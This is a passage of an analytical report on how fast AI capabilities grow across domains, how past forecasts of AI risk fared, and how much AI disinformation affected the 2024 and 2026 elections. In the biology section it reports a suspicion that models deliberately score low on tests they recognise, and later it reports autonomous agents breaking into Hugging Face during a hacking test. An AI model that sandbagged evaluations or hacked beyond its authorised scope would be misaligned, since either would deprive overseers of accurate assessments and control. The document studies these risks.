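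Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

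Staff opinion is poor evidence either way. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Workers can also write code much faster while the project still has to wait for experiments to finish.

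OpenAI's figures look less dramatic. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the models OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. It also reports that between March and November, the share of real 2–4 hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of 4–8 hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The length of task the agents could handle at this modest level of reliability therefore more than doubled in eight months, since they did better on 4–8 hour tasks in November than on 2–4 hour tasks in March.

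Naam finds much slower growth at OpenAI between June and October when he requires an 80% success rate. Both findings can be true if agents are improving at hard tasks but still failing too often on easy ones. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

### Biology

The Virology Capabilities Test showed that language models already outscore human experts on written tests of virology, but the newest results suggest that scores are not rising steadily. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did slightly worse than earlier models on the easier of OpenAI's two tiers of biological tests and made small net progress on the harder tier. He suspects that models may be recognising the tests and deliberately scoring low. A simpler possibility is that the easier tests no longer separate good models from better ones.

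A trial published in February 2026 measured practical skill by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without access to AI. Access had no significant effect on the primary outcome. The trial is the best evidence available on biological uplift, the improvement AI gives a person over what they could do with other tools, because random assignment rules out the possibility that more skilled people chose to use AI.

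A finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out a real one. In a hypothetical trial with two equal groups, suppose 4 people succeeded without AI and 8 with it. The success rate would have doubled, but chance alone could easily produce a gap that small. The participants in the actual trial used models from mid-2025, and the result makes a large uplift from those models less likely. It can't show whether uplift is growing, because that requires at least two measurements, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

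### Why the rates can't share one scale

The latest figures use units that have little in common.

| Domain | Unit | Latest growth figure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Human hours per task, at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal) |
| Cyber offence | Human hours per hacking task | Doubling every 4.7 months, with newer models above trend (AI Security Institute) |
| AI research automation | Points on a capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic (The Indian Express) |
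| Biology | Test scores, or novices' success in the laboratory | None |

A percentage score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100, but a measure in hours can, so the same steady improvement can look like a plateau in percentages and explosive growth in hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the size of an improvement need an interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. AI capability has no such scale. The claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled is therefore about points on its index, and an equally sensible index could give a different multiple.

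Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the Epoch index went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. But the conversion rate comes from software tasks, and the same conversion overshot real work at OpenAI by a factor of 33. Nobody has a comparable rate for virology or persuasion.

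Even two domains measured in hours can't be compared directly. An extra hour of programming ability may have quite different consequences from an extra hour of hacking ability, and neither measures how many more people could now cause harm. A doubling time of 3.6 months in one domain and 4.7 months in another is therefore no reason to rank the first above the second.

### What automatic grading does to the picture

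In domains with checkable answers, automatic grading speeds up training and also makes progress easy to measure, because the same kind of program can score tests. Capabilities in these domains therefore tend to grow quickly and to be measured often.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in a format that recent training had not targeted, but it had too little earlier data to rule it out.

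Models did much worse on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment. METR staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Staff had to read the proposed evaluations to judge them, which is why few groups run such tests often.

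The same contrast exists within OpenAI, though less clearly. Its agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 29% of attempts at building environments for training and testing models. They succeeded in only 25% of attempts at writing code to run and serve models, so having checkable answers doesn't guarantee success.

METR has also found similar exponential trends outside its main suite, starting from different levels. A ranking therefore shouldn't assume that growth is slow in every domain that lacks a good automatic test. Where nobody has measured growth, the ranking should give a wide range rather than zero. Otherwise funders will mistake the domains that are easiest to test for those becoming dangerous fastest.

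### Does faster growth in scores mean faster growth in harm?

Test scores in cyber offence correctly indicated that the danger was growing. They climbed for years, and in 2026 AI agents carried out several serious hacking incidents. But attacks may not increase as fast as scores. At the institute's original doubling time of 8 months, capability grows by 68% in half a year. Recorded identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and AI may have caused only part of that rise. One comparison can't establish a general ratio, but this one doesn't support the assumption that attacks double whenever test performance does.

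According to OpenAI's records, the daily work its agents did per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days, an elevenfold increase. Yet its index has risen only about 17% faster than Epoch's longer-run estimate, so estimating the speed-up from the volume of AI labour would have greatly overstated it. Some of the benefit may take months to appear, and some of the agents' work probably replaced tasks that mattered little.

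Harm can also increase sharply while average benchmark scores barely change, if a model becomes able to help with the one step that had been stopping novices. A steep rise in scores is therefore more useful for deciding when to repeat a laboratory trial or simulated attack than for predicting how much damage to expect.

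## Early predictions of which capability would arrive first

Trends show how quickly capabilities have grown, but ranking risks also requires guessing what comes next. Since 2021, company heads, government agencies and forecasting groups have published their guesses, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

A forecaster can misjudge what AI will be able to do, or predict that correctly and still misjudge how much harm will follow. For example, someone who predicted that AI would write convincing propaganda by 2025, and that this propaganda would decide elections, could be right about the capability but wrong about its effect. A forecaster who misjudged the capability should examine test results more closely, while one who misjudged the harm should examine what else has to happen before the capability causes harm.

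### Persuasion

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). A fair test of this prediction is whether AI is better than the most skilled people at changing minds while people are still better at other kinds of thinking.

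*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did in text chat. The AI had no lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. People still do better at some work that calls for judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

But Altman's claim was weaker than it sounded. A system that outdid people at everything would outdo them at persuasion too, so persuasion could hardly come later. The prediction adds only that it would come "well before", and nobody can measure that gap until superhuman general intelligence exists. Altman also didn't claim that persuasion would come before hacking or programming, although it's easy to read the post that way. He was still worried about persuasion in October 2025, when he explained why accidental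 persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post describing how AI might develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the post remarkably accurate, but lists a rise in AI-generated propaganda among the predictions that failed to come true. The 2024 elections are a fuller test of forecasts about AI propaganda.

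### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that misinformation was among the risks of existing AI systems, that large-scale misuse of science was two to three years away, and that loss of control was a long-term problem (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Biology worried him most among the sciences. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to test whether models could supply the steps of a biological attack that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would supply all of them within two to three years.

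Whether he was right depends on what counts as supplying a step. If answering a specialist's questions counts, good evidence supports him. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The test covers the kind of troubleshooting that textbooks leave out, though not every step of an attack.

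If Amodei's prediction means that AI could get a novice through the laboratory work, the evidence is against it, at least for models from mid-2025. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial to see how many of 153 novices could grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus within eight weeks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with AI completed all three tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the two groups were about the same size, that is four people against five. The trial doesn't show what happened in the second half of the period Amodei's prediction covered, when models were better.

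Specialists underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025), the institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Most expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey. Later, before Active Site had its results, the institute asked 77 forecasters how the novices would do. Their median guess was that 27% of those with AI would succeed, or about 20 people. Only four did, a gap much too large to attribute to chance. Virologists were furthest off, with a median guess of 40%.

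The median expert in the earlier study put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI did match them, yet the 77 later forecasters still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar disaster. Among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the panels were different and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. Still, the later forecasters don't seem to have found the virology result as alarming as the earlier panel expected.

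### Cyberattacks

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a two-year forecast titled *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The NCSC rated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack. It expected the largest gain in phishing and other deception by unskilled criminals, and little or none in moving from one machine to another inside a network. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. Its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary", as Greenberg reported in *NCSC Warns Ransomware Threat to Rise with AI*.

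This forecast held up well. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and testers first saw a model complete expert-level ones in 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The NCSC published its next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It now expected the most important development to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws, which fits the surge in discovered vulnerabilities in 2026. But it also judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and thought skilled people would have to stay involved.

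The largely automated intrusion reported in November 2025 was consistent with that, since people still made the critical decisions. In July 2026, autonomous AI from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* mentions the incident because it happened just after the institute's survey closed. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that about 700 agents took part while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill.

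So the NCSC underestimated the capability. This doesn't settle its forecast about attackers, because no criminal or foreign government sent the agents. The NCSC had also warned that "technical surprise is likely", and it uses "unlikely" for a range of probabilities, so one surprise doesn't prove its judgment was unreasonable.

Forecasters outside government made the same kind of error. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict test scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, was 62%, but the best score was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought developers would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

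Some of the error came from the questionnaire. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) acknowledges that the questionnaire gave the best existing score as 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have predicted 72% and halved their error.

### Programming, autonomy and AI research

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. One miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents also predicted too high a score for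 the end of the year, 88% against an actual 80.9%. All the models that Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a model scoring 88% would have had to solve more than all of them combined.

The scenario also predicted that the leading model would be a good hacker by late 2025. Early in 2026 the group judged that models were very strong at helping people hack, but that it was unclear how well they could hack on their own. That became clear a few months later with the Hugging Face break-in. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects superhuman hacking skill in 2027, so that prediction can't be graded yet.

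The accuracy of the autonomy forecast depends on which version is used. The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the group's model. That run gives a horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, while the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about one working week. At one doubling every 3.6 months, closing that gap would take almost six more months, or longer if the one-week figure is for a 50% success rate.

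The group's prediction about AI research automation was more accurate than it first thought. The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and the group considered actual progress to be behind that schedule. In November, METR estimated a 1.9-fold faster pace at Anthropic, with most of the speedup due to AI. That is close to the prediction, although METR's estimate measures pace in index points rather than research speed.

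Problems with controlling autonomous systems began sooner than Amodei predicted. He expected them only in the long term, after the danger from biology, and called such risks "abstract and distant". The Hugging Face break-in happened just under three years after he testified, within the window he had given for biology. His long-term category also included threats to humanity as a whole, and nothing like that has happened.

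### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings

The AI Digest survey also asked its respondents how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk rating in each of four domains by the end of 2025. The median answers were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for persuasion, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The ratings for autonomy and cybersecurity rose within months. Nobody can grade the persuasion forecast, because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025. AI Digest considered the weapons question impossible to resolve after OpenAI redefined the category, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

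A forecast of 30% isn't simply wrong when the event happens. The Brier score gives partial credit by taking the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts score 0.12 for autonomy, 0.16 for cybersecurity and 0.49 for weapons. The average is 0.26, or 0.14 without the disputed weapons question. Respondents therefore look either well informed or no better than someone who always answers 50%, depending on how that question is settled. Their percentages also don't show which capability they expected first, because autonomy and cybersecurity only had to rise from "low" to "medium", while weapons had to rise from "medium" to "high".

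### The grades

The table lists the forecasts that are specific enough to grade, in order of date.

| Forecaster | Prediction | About | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI-generated propaganda rises | Harm | No such rise, according to Astral Codex Ten | Too early |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Without safeguards, AI can supply every missing step of a biological attack in 2–3 years | Capability | Matched virologists on a test in April 2025; no measurable help to novices in mid-2025 | Supported on tests, unproven in the laboratory |
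| Amodei, July 2023 | Biology becomes dangerous before autonomy does | Order | Agents broke into a company in July 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Altman, October 2023 | Superhuman persuasion comes well before superhuman general intelligence | Order | AI beats elite debaters in text chat | Right so far |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Most help in deception; advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | Order and date | First expert-level hacking tasks completed in 2025 | Right |
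| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | 62% on Cybench by end of 2025 | Capability | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | Capability | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| Williams and colleagues' experts | AI matches top virologists after 2030 | Capability | April 2025 | Over five years too slow |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Capability | 74.5% | Too fast |
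| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Leading model is a good hacker by late 2025 | Capability | Strong assistant by then, effective alone by July 2026 | About right |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Capability and use | Agents managed a break-in during a test in July 2026 | Too slow on capability, open on attackers |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters, 2025 | 27% of novices with AI succeed in the laboratory | Practical uplift | 5.2% | Far too high |

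Only three of these predictions are about order. Altman's was almost bound to be right by definition, and the NCSC ranked stages of a cyberattack, which is easier than ranking whole risk domains. Amodei's is the only real attempt to order domains, and he seems to have got autonomy wrong. One case can't show whether forecasters are generally bad at predicting the order.

There is more evidence about dates and levels. Forecasters underestimated progress on hacking and the virology test, but overestimated it on programming scores, novices' laboratory work and propaganda. Moving every forecast earlier would therefore make about half of them worse.

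Every forecast that was too slow was about something a model does on a computer. Two of the biggest overestimates, propaganda and laboratory work, depended on what people would do with AI or how they would respond to it. The programming scores don't fit this pattern, but those forecasts were only slightly off. A funder could reasonably expect models to pass a test sooner than experts estimate, and be more sceptical of estimates of what will happen to people as a result.

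Even that lesson is tentative. The twelve predictions come from seven people or groups, counting Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project as one because he helped write its scenario. The AI Futures Project also helped Epoch AI analyse the AI Digest survey. The sample is also far from random, because people tend to remember bold predictions.

### Warnings that led to safeguards

Forecasters can defend a warning that didn't come true by arguing that people acted on it. Amodei made his prediction explicitly conditional on a lack of safeguards, but the summary in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* omits that condition. Anthropic had already trained its model to refuse dangerous biology questions when he testified. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because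 their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Three years without a human-caused epidemic is very weak evidence that the warnings were exaggerated or that the safeguards worked. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of three years without one would be 99.1%. If the yearly chance were 1.5%, it would still be 95.6%.

Active Site's trial is better evidence because the organisers removed the biological safeguards from some of the models. Novices still gained no measurable advantage, so safeguards are probably not the main reason novices failed with models from mid-2025.

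For later models the defence is more plausible, but the protection is incomplete. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25%, and that a package of safeguards would reduce it to 0.4%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the package included keeping the most advanced models closed, making their safeguards hard to bypass, and requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. But anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, which outscores human experts on the virology test. If such models could enable a novice to carry out an attack, the safeguards on closed models wouldn't prevent it.

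A warning can be worthwhile even if its date was wrong, since adding a safeguard a year early may do little harm compared with adding it a year late. But forecasters who claim credit whether or not the harm occurs will never find out if they were right. The fairest check is to repeat the laboratory trial using newer models with their safeguards removed. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030.

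## AI disinformation in the 2024 elections and after

The biggest test of forecasts about AI propaganda came in 2023 and 2024, when nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press's *The AI Election Panic*. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, cite a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

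The Forum's ranking covered all false information, whether people or AI produced it. Counting AI fakes can therefore test the fear about AI disinformation, but not the ranking as a whole.

### What researchers counted

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, searched public sources for viral AI-made disinformation and deepfakes in the British, French and European Parliament elections during June and July 2024. It confirmed 16 cases in Britain, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Simon and Altay report that it counted 11 in the French and European elections, for a total of 27. In an earlier tally, CETaS found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections, though some of the 112 hadn't yet taken place, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled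 influence operations* (2024).

CETaS described the volume of viral AI disinformation in the American presidential campaign as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The disinformation included bot farms posing as American voters, according to the news site DIGIT. In January 2025, Stockwell told the British Parliament in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that CETaS had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful impact on any 2024 result.

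In the Knight essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined all 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four others were financial scams, and the remaining 35 were deceptive political content. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may be missing many entries. It also depends on what reporters noticed, so it is a better guide to how people used AI than to how often they did.

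Other groups took a set of messages or fact-checks and estimated how much of it involved AI. Simon and Altay collected these estimates in their July 2025 review.

| Place | Material examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
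| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The shares are consistently low, but they all depend on somebody recognising the AI content. A fake video often has visible flaws, while a post written by a chatbot looks like any other post. The counts are therefore more reliable for images, audio and video than for text.

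### Why the effect seems to have been small

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly emphasize demand for misinformation. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but not cheaper to get in front of people, whose attention is limited. People who consume a lot of misinformation mostly seek it out because it fits what they already believe, so additional fake stories compete with existing ones for the same readers. CETaS similarly found that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

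The argument is weaker when people want information and little is available. After federal immigration officers killed two people in Minneapolis, AI-made images of the shootings filled social media within hours, and mainstream news outlets widely circulated one of them, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence in these situations. Kapoor and Narayanan think their analysis applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the parties already reach most voters.

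Changing votes is also hard with any tool. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. If campaigns with large budgets achieve so little, a fake video from an unknown account will probably achieve less. But this evidence concerns ads and canvassing, and conversations with chatbots do change opinions in experiments. Researchers usually pay people to take part in those experiments, while a propagandist would have to find another way to start the conversation.

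Someone who wants to deceive voters doesn't need AI. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring actors, video editors or Photoshop experts to make each deceptive item they examined would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. One video in the American campaign slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, an editor cut "not" from a clip of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made ones.

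AI's cost advantage grows with volume, however. At $200 each, 10,000 different fakes would cost $2 million to make by hand but very little with AI. AI could therefore greatly help an operation that needs thousands of articles and invented authors, though it is of almost no use to one that needs a single shocking video.

The remaining explanation is that companies and authorities acted. Late in the American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. After calls using an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, the US communications regulator fined the perpetrator $6 million. Carr and Köhler (2024) report in *AI-pocalypse Now?* that those calls and the deepfakes aimed at Taiwan's election were quickly exposed. They found AI disinformation less common and less influential than most people had expected.

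The explanation that safeguards kept the effect small has the least evidence, because there is no comparable election without them. It also matters most for setting priorities. If it is right, removing safeguards could bring the danger back, whereas an effect kept small by voters' indifference would stay small without them. Meta and X have already dropped one safeguard, replacing professional fact-checking with notes written by users, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

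### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested these explanations with much more AI content. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 ads made at least partly with AI, with more than $187 million spent on them, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. That was roughly 3,700 times the spending it had found in 2024, about $50,000. Only 27% of the AI ads it had found by 11 October carried an AI disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

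Much of this money paid for ads that were not deceptive. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the project's researchers describe everything from subtle touch-ups to hyperrealistic deepfakes. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed him in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse, a scene few viewers can have mistaken for news footage.

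More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans. Many of them lost, and El-Sayed won. Strategists interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the ads had made little difference, partly because so many were absurd. In March, strategists and experts had told Reuters that the ads appeared to be effective, but neither judgment was based on a measurement of votes.

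The election results don't show whether the AI ads worked. Many polls had predicted a Democratic victory, so the ads could have had no effect, backfired or narrowed some Republican defeats. In Texas, for example, an AI ad supporting Ken Paxton in the Republican Senate primary showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. His campaign and supporters then made several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, and Paxton lost. Judging the ads by who won would suggest that they worked in the primary but not in the general election. Comparing similar Republican candidates who did and didn't use AI would be more informative.

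Foreign operations also had little visible success. According to CNA, three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles. US intelligence agencies found Russian and Iranian efforts to sway voters, but these appeared minimal overall. The demand explanation predicts this, though Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore points out that some operations may come to light only much later.

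One Iranian operation found a way to reach readers by using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their stories, which it offered to small and medium-sized news outlets. The operatives aimed to place almost 100 articles, and legitimate outlets published some of them, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Simon and Altay had argued that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, but these operatives relied on the trust that readers already had in real outlets. Most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran rather than the midterms, and publication doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. Still, the case shows that AI-written text can be used to place false journalists' work in legitimate outlets, a task for which a deepfake video would be useless.

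### How small an effect could researchers detect?

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, even imperfect data would have shown it, for instance as a gap between polls and results. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. That is a fair reading, and the difference between strong and subtle effects can be quantified.

Suppose researchers could randomly protect half of a group of voters from AI disinformation and then compare how the two halves voted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about

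$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

voters in each half, where $p$ is the share who vote for a given candidate. In an even race, a five-point difference requires about 1,600 voters in each half. A difference of half a point requires about 157,000. Yet moving half a point from one candidate to the other changes the margin by a full point, which is enough to decide a very close election.

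Opinion polls are much too coarse for this. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points on each candidate's share, and averaging many polls doesn't remove the errors they have in common. The advertising experiment with 1.7 million voters was large enough, and it detected small effects on turnout. None of the 2024 studies of AI disinformation was such an experiment. CETaS and WIRED collected incidents and fact-checkers sorted claims, so their work shows how much AI content people found rather than how it affected voters.

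Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that seemed to show the pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both the recording's spread and the result. They may well be right, but with a single election and no comparison group, nobody can rule out that the recording changed some votes.

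Disinformation that sways only a few voters is most likely to change the result in a small election. The fake Biden call reached up to 20,000 people. If it had kept 1% of them from voting, the loss of up to 200 votes would rarely change a statewide result but could easily decide a town council seat. Stockwell also considers local races more vulnerable because voters are more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers monitor the races.

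Researchers who monitor public posts can't see what people forward to relatives on WhatsApp. The Indian study examined two million messages from a private messaging app and found fewer than two dozen AI-made items among the viral ones, so it is unlikely that AI fakes were spreading widely in India out of researchers' sight. But a search for viral messages would miss content written for one recipient, which AI makes easy to produce.

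### Do findings about 2024 carry over?

The argument for this is that voters' limited attention and entrenched party loyalty will persist as video generators improve. The midterms support it, since a huge increase in spending on AI ads produced no obvious change in how people voted. Earlier releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023, raised similar fears, but the predicted wave of disinformation did not follow.

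Stockwell noted in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) that the tools had evolved rapidly by late 2025. The way people encounter AI is also changing. In 2024, most of the worry was about fakes that had to compete for attention in crowded feeds. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate has already given it their attention, so limited attention offers much less protection.

Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). But about 40% of respondents in a survey by a political consultants' foundation had received election details through an AI search summary (The Standard, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?*, 2026). Political groups on the left and right have begun studying how to influence what chatbots tell people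 about candidates.

Tests of chatbots' answers about elections have had mixed results. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote accurately about 92 to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish, according to Bode and Groome. Chatbots also consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute. However, most of them couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including those they had made themselves, as Ahmed reports. For now, a chatbot is more likely to correct a voter than mislead them, but that depends on choices developers could reverse.

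### From "no measurable effect" to "low priority"

A funder who reads the 2024 studies might reasonably rank AI election fakes lower. If researchers can't find an effect on results, the expected harm from altered results is probably smaller than people feared in January 2024. Simon and Altay add that attention to AI can distract from voter disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists. Alarm about AI fakes can also do harm. In the 2024 British election, people wrongly accused a candidate of being fake because his profile picture looked edited with AI, and the rumour led to online abuse against him.

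AI disinformation can also cause harms other than altered results. In the same election, people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, and Stockwell warns that this could discourage women from standing. Realistic fakes also make it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made, which is known as the "liar's dividend". Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University considers the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes, and election results can't show that loss.

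The evidence on trust is also thin. A survey by the University of California San Diego found that about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. The survey measures worry, some of which may come from news coverage of deepfakes rather than from the deepfakes themselves. Before campaigners against disinformation count that worry as damage done by AI, they need to ask how much of it their own warnings caused.

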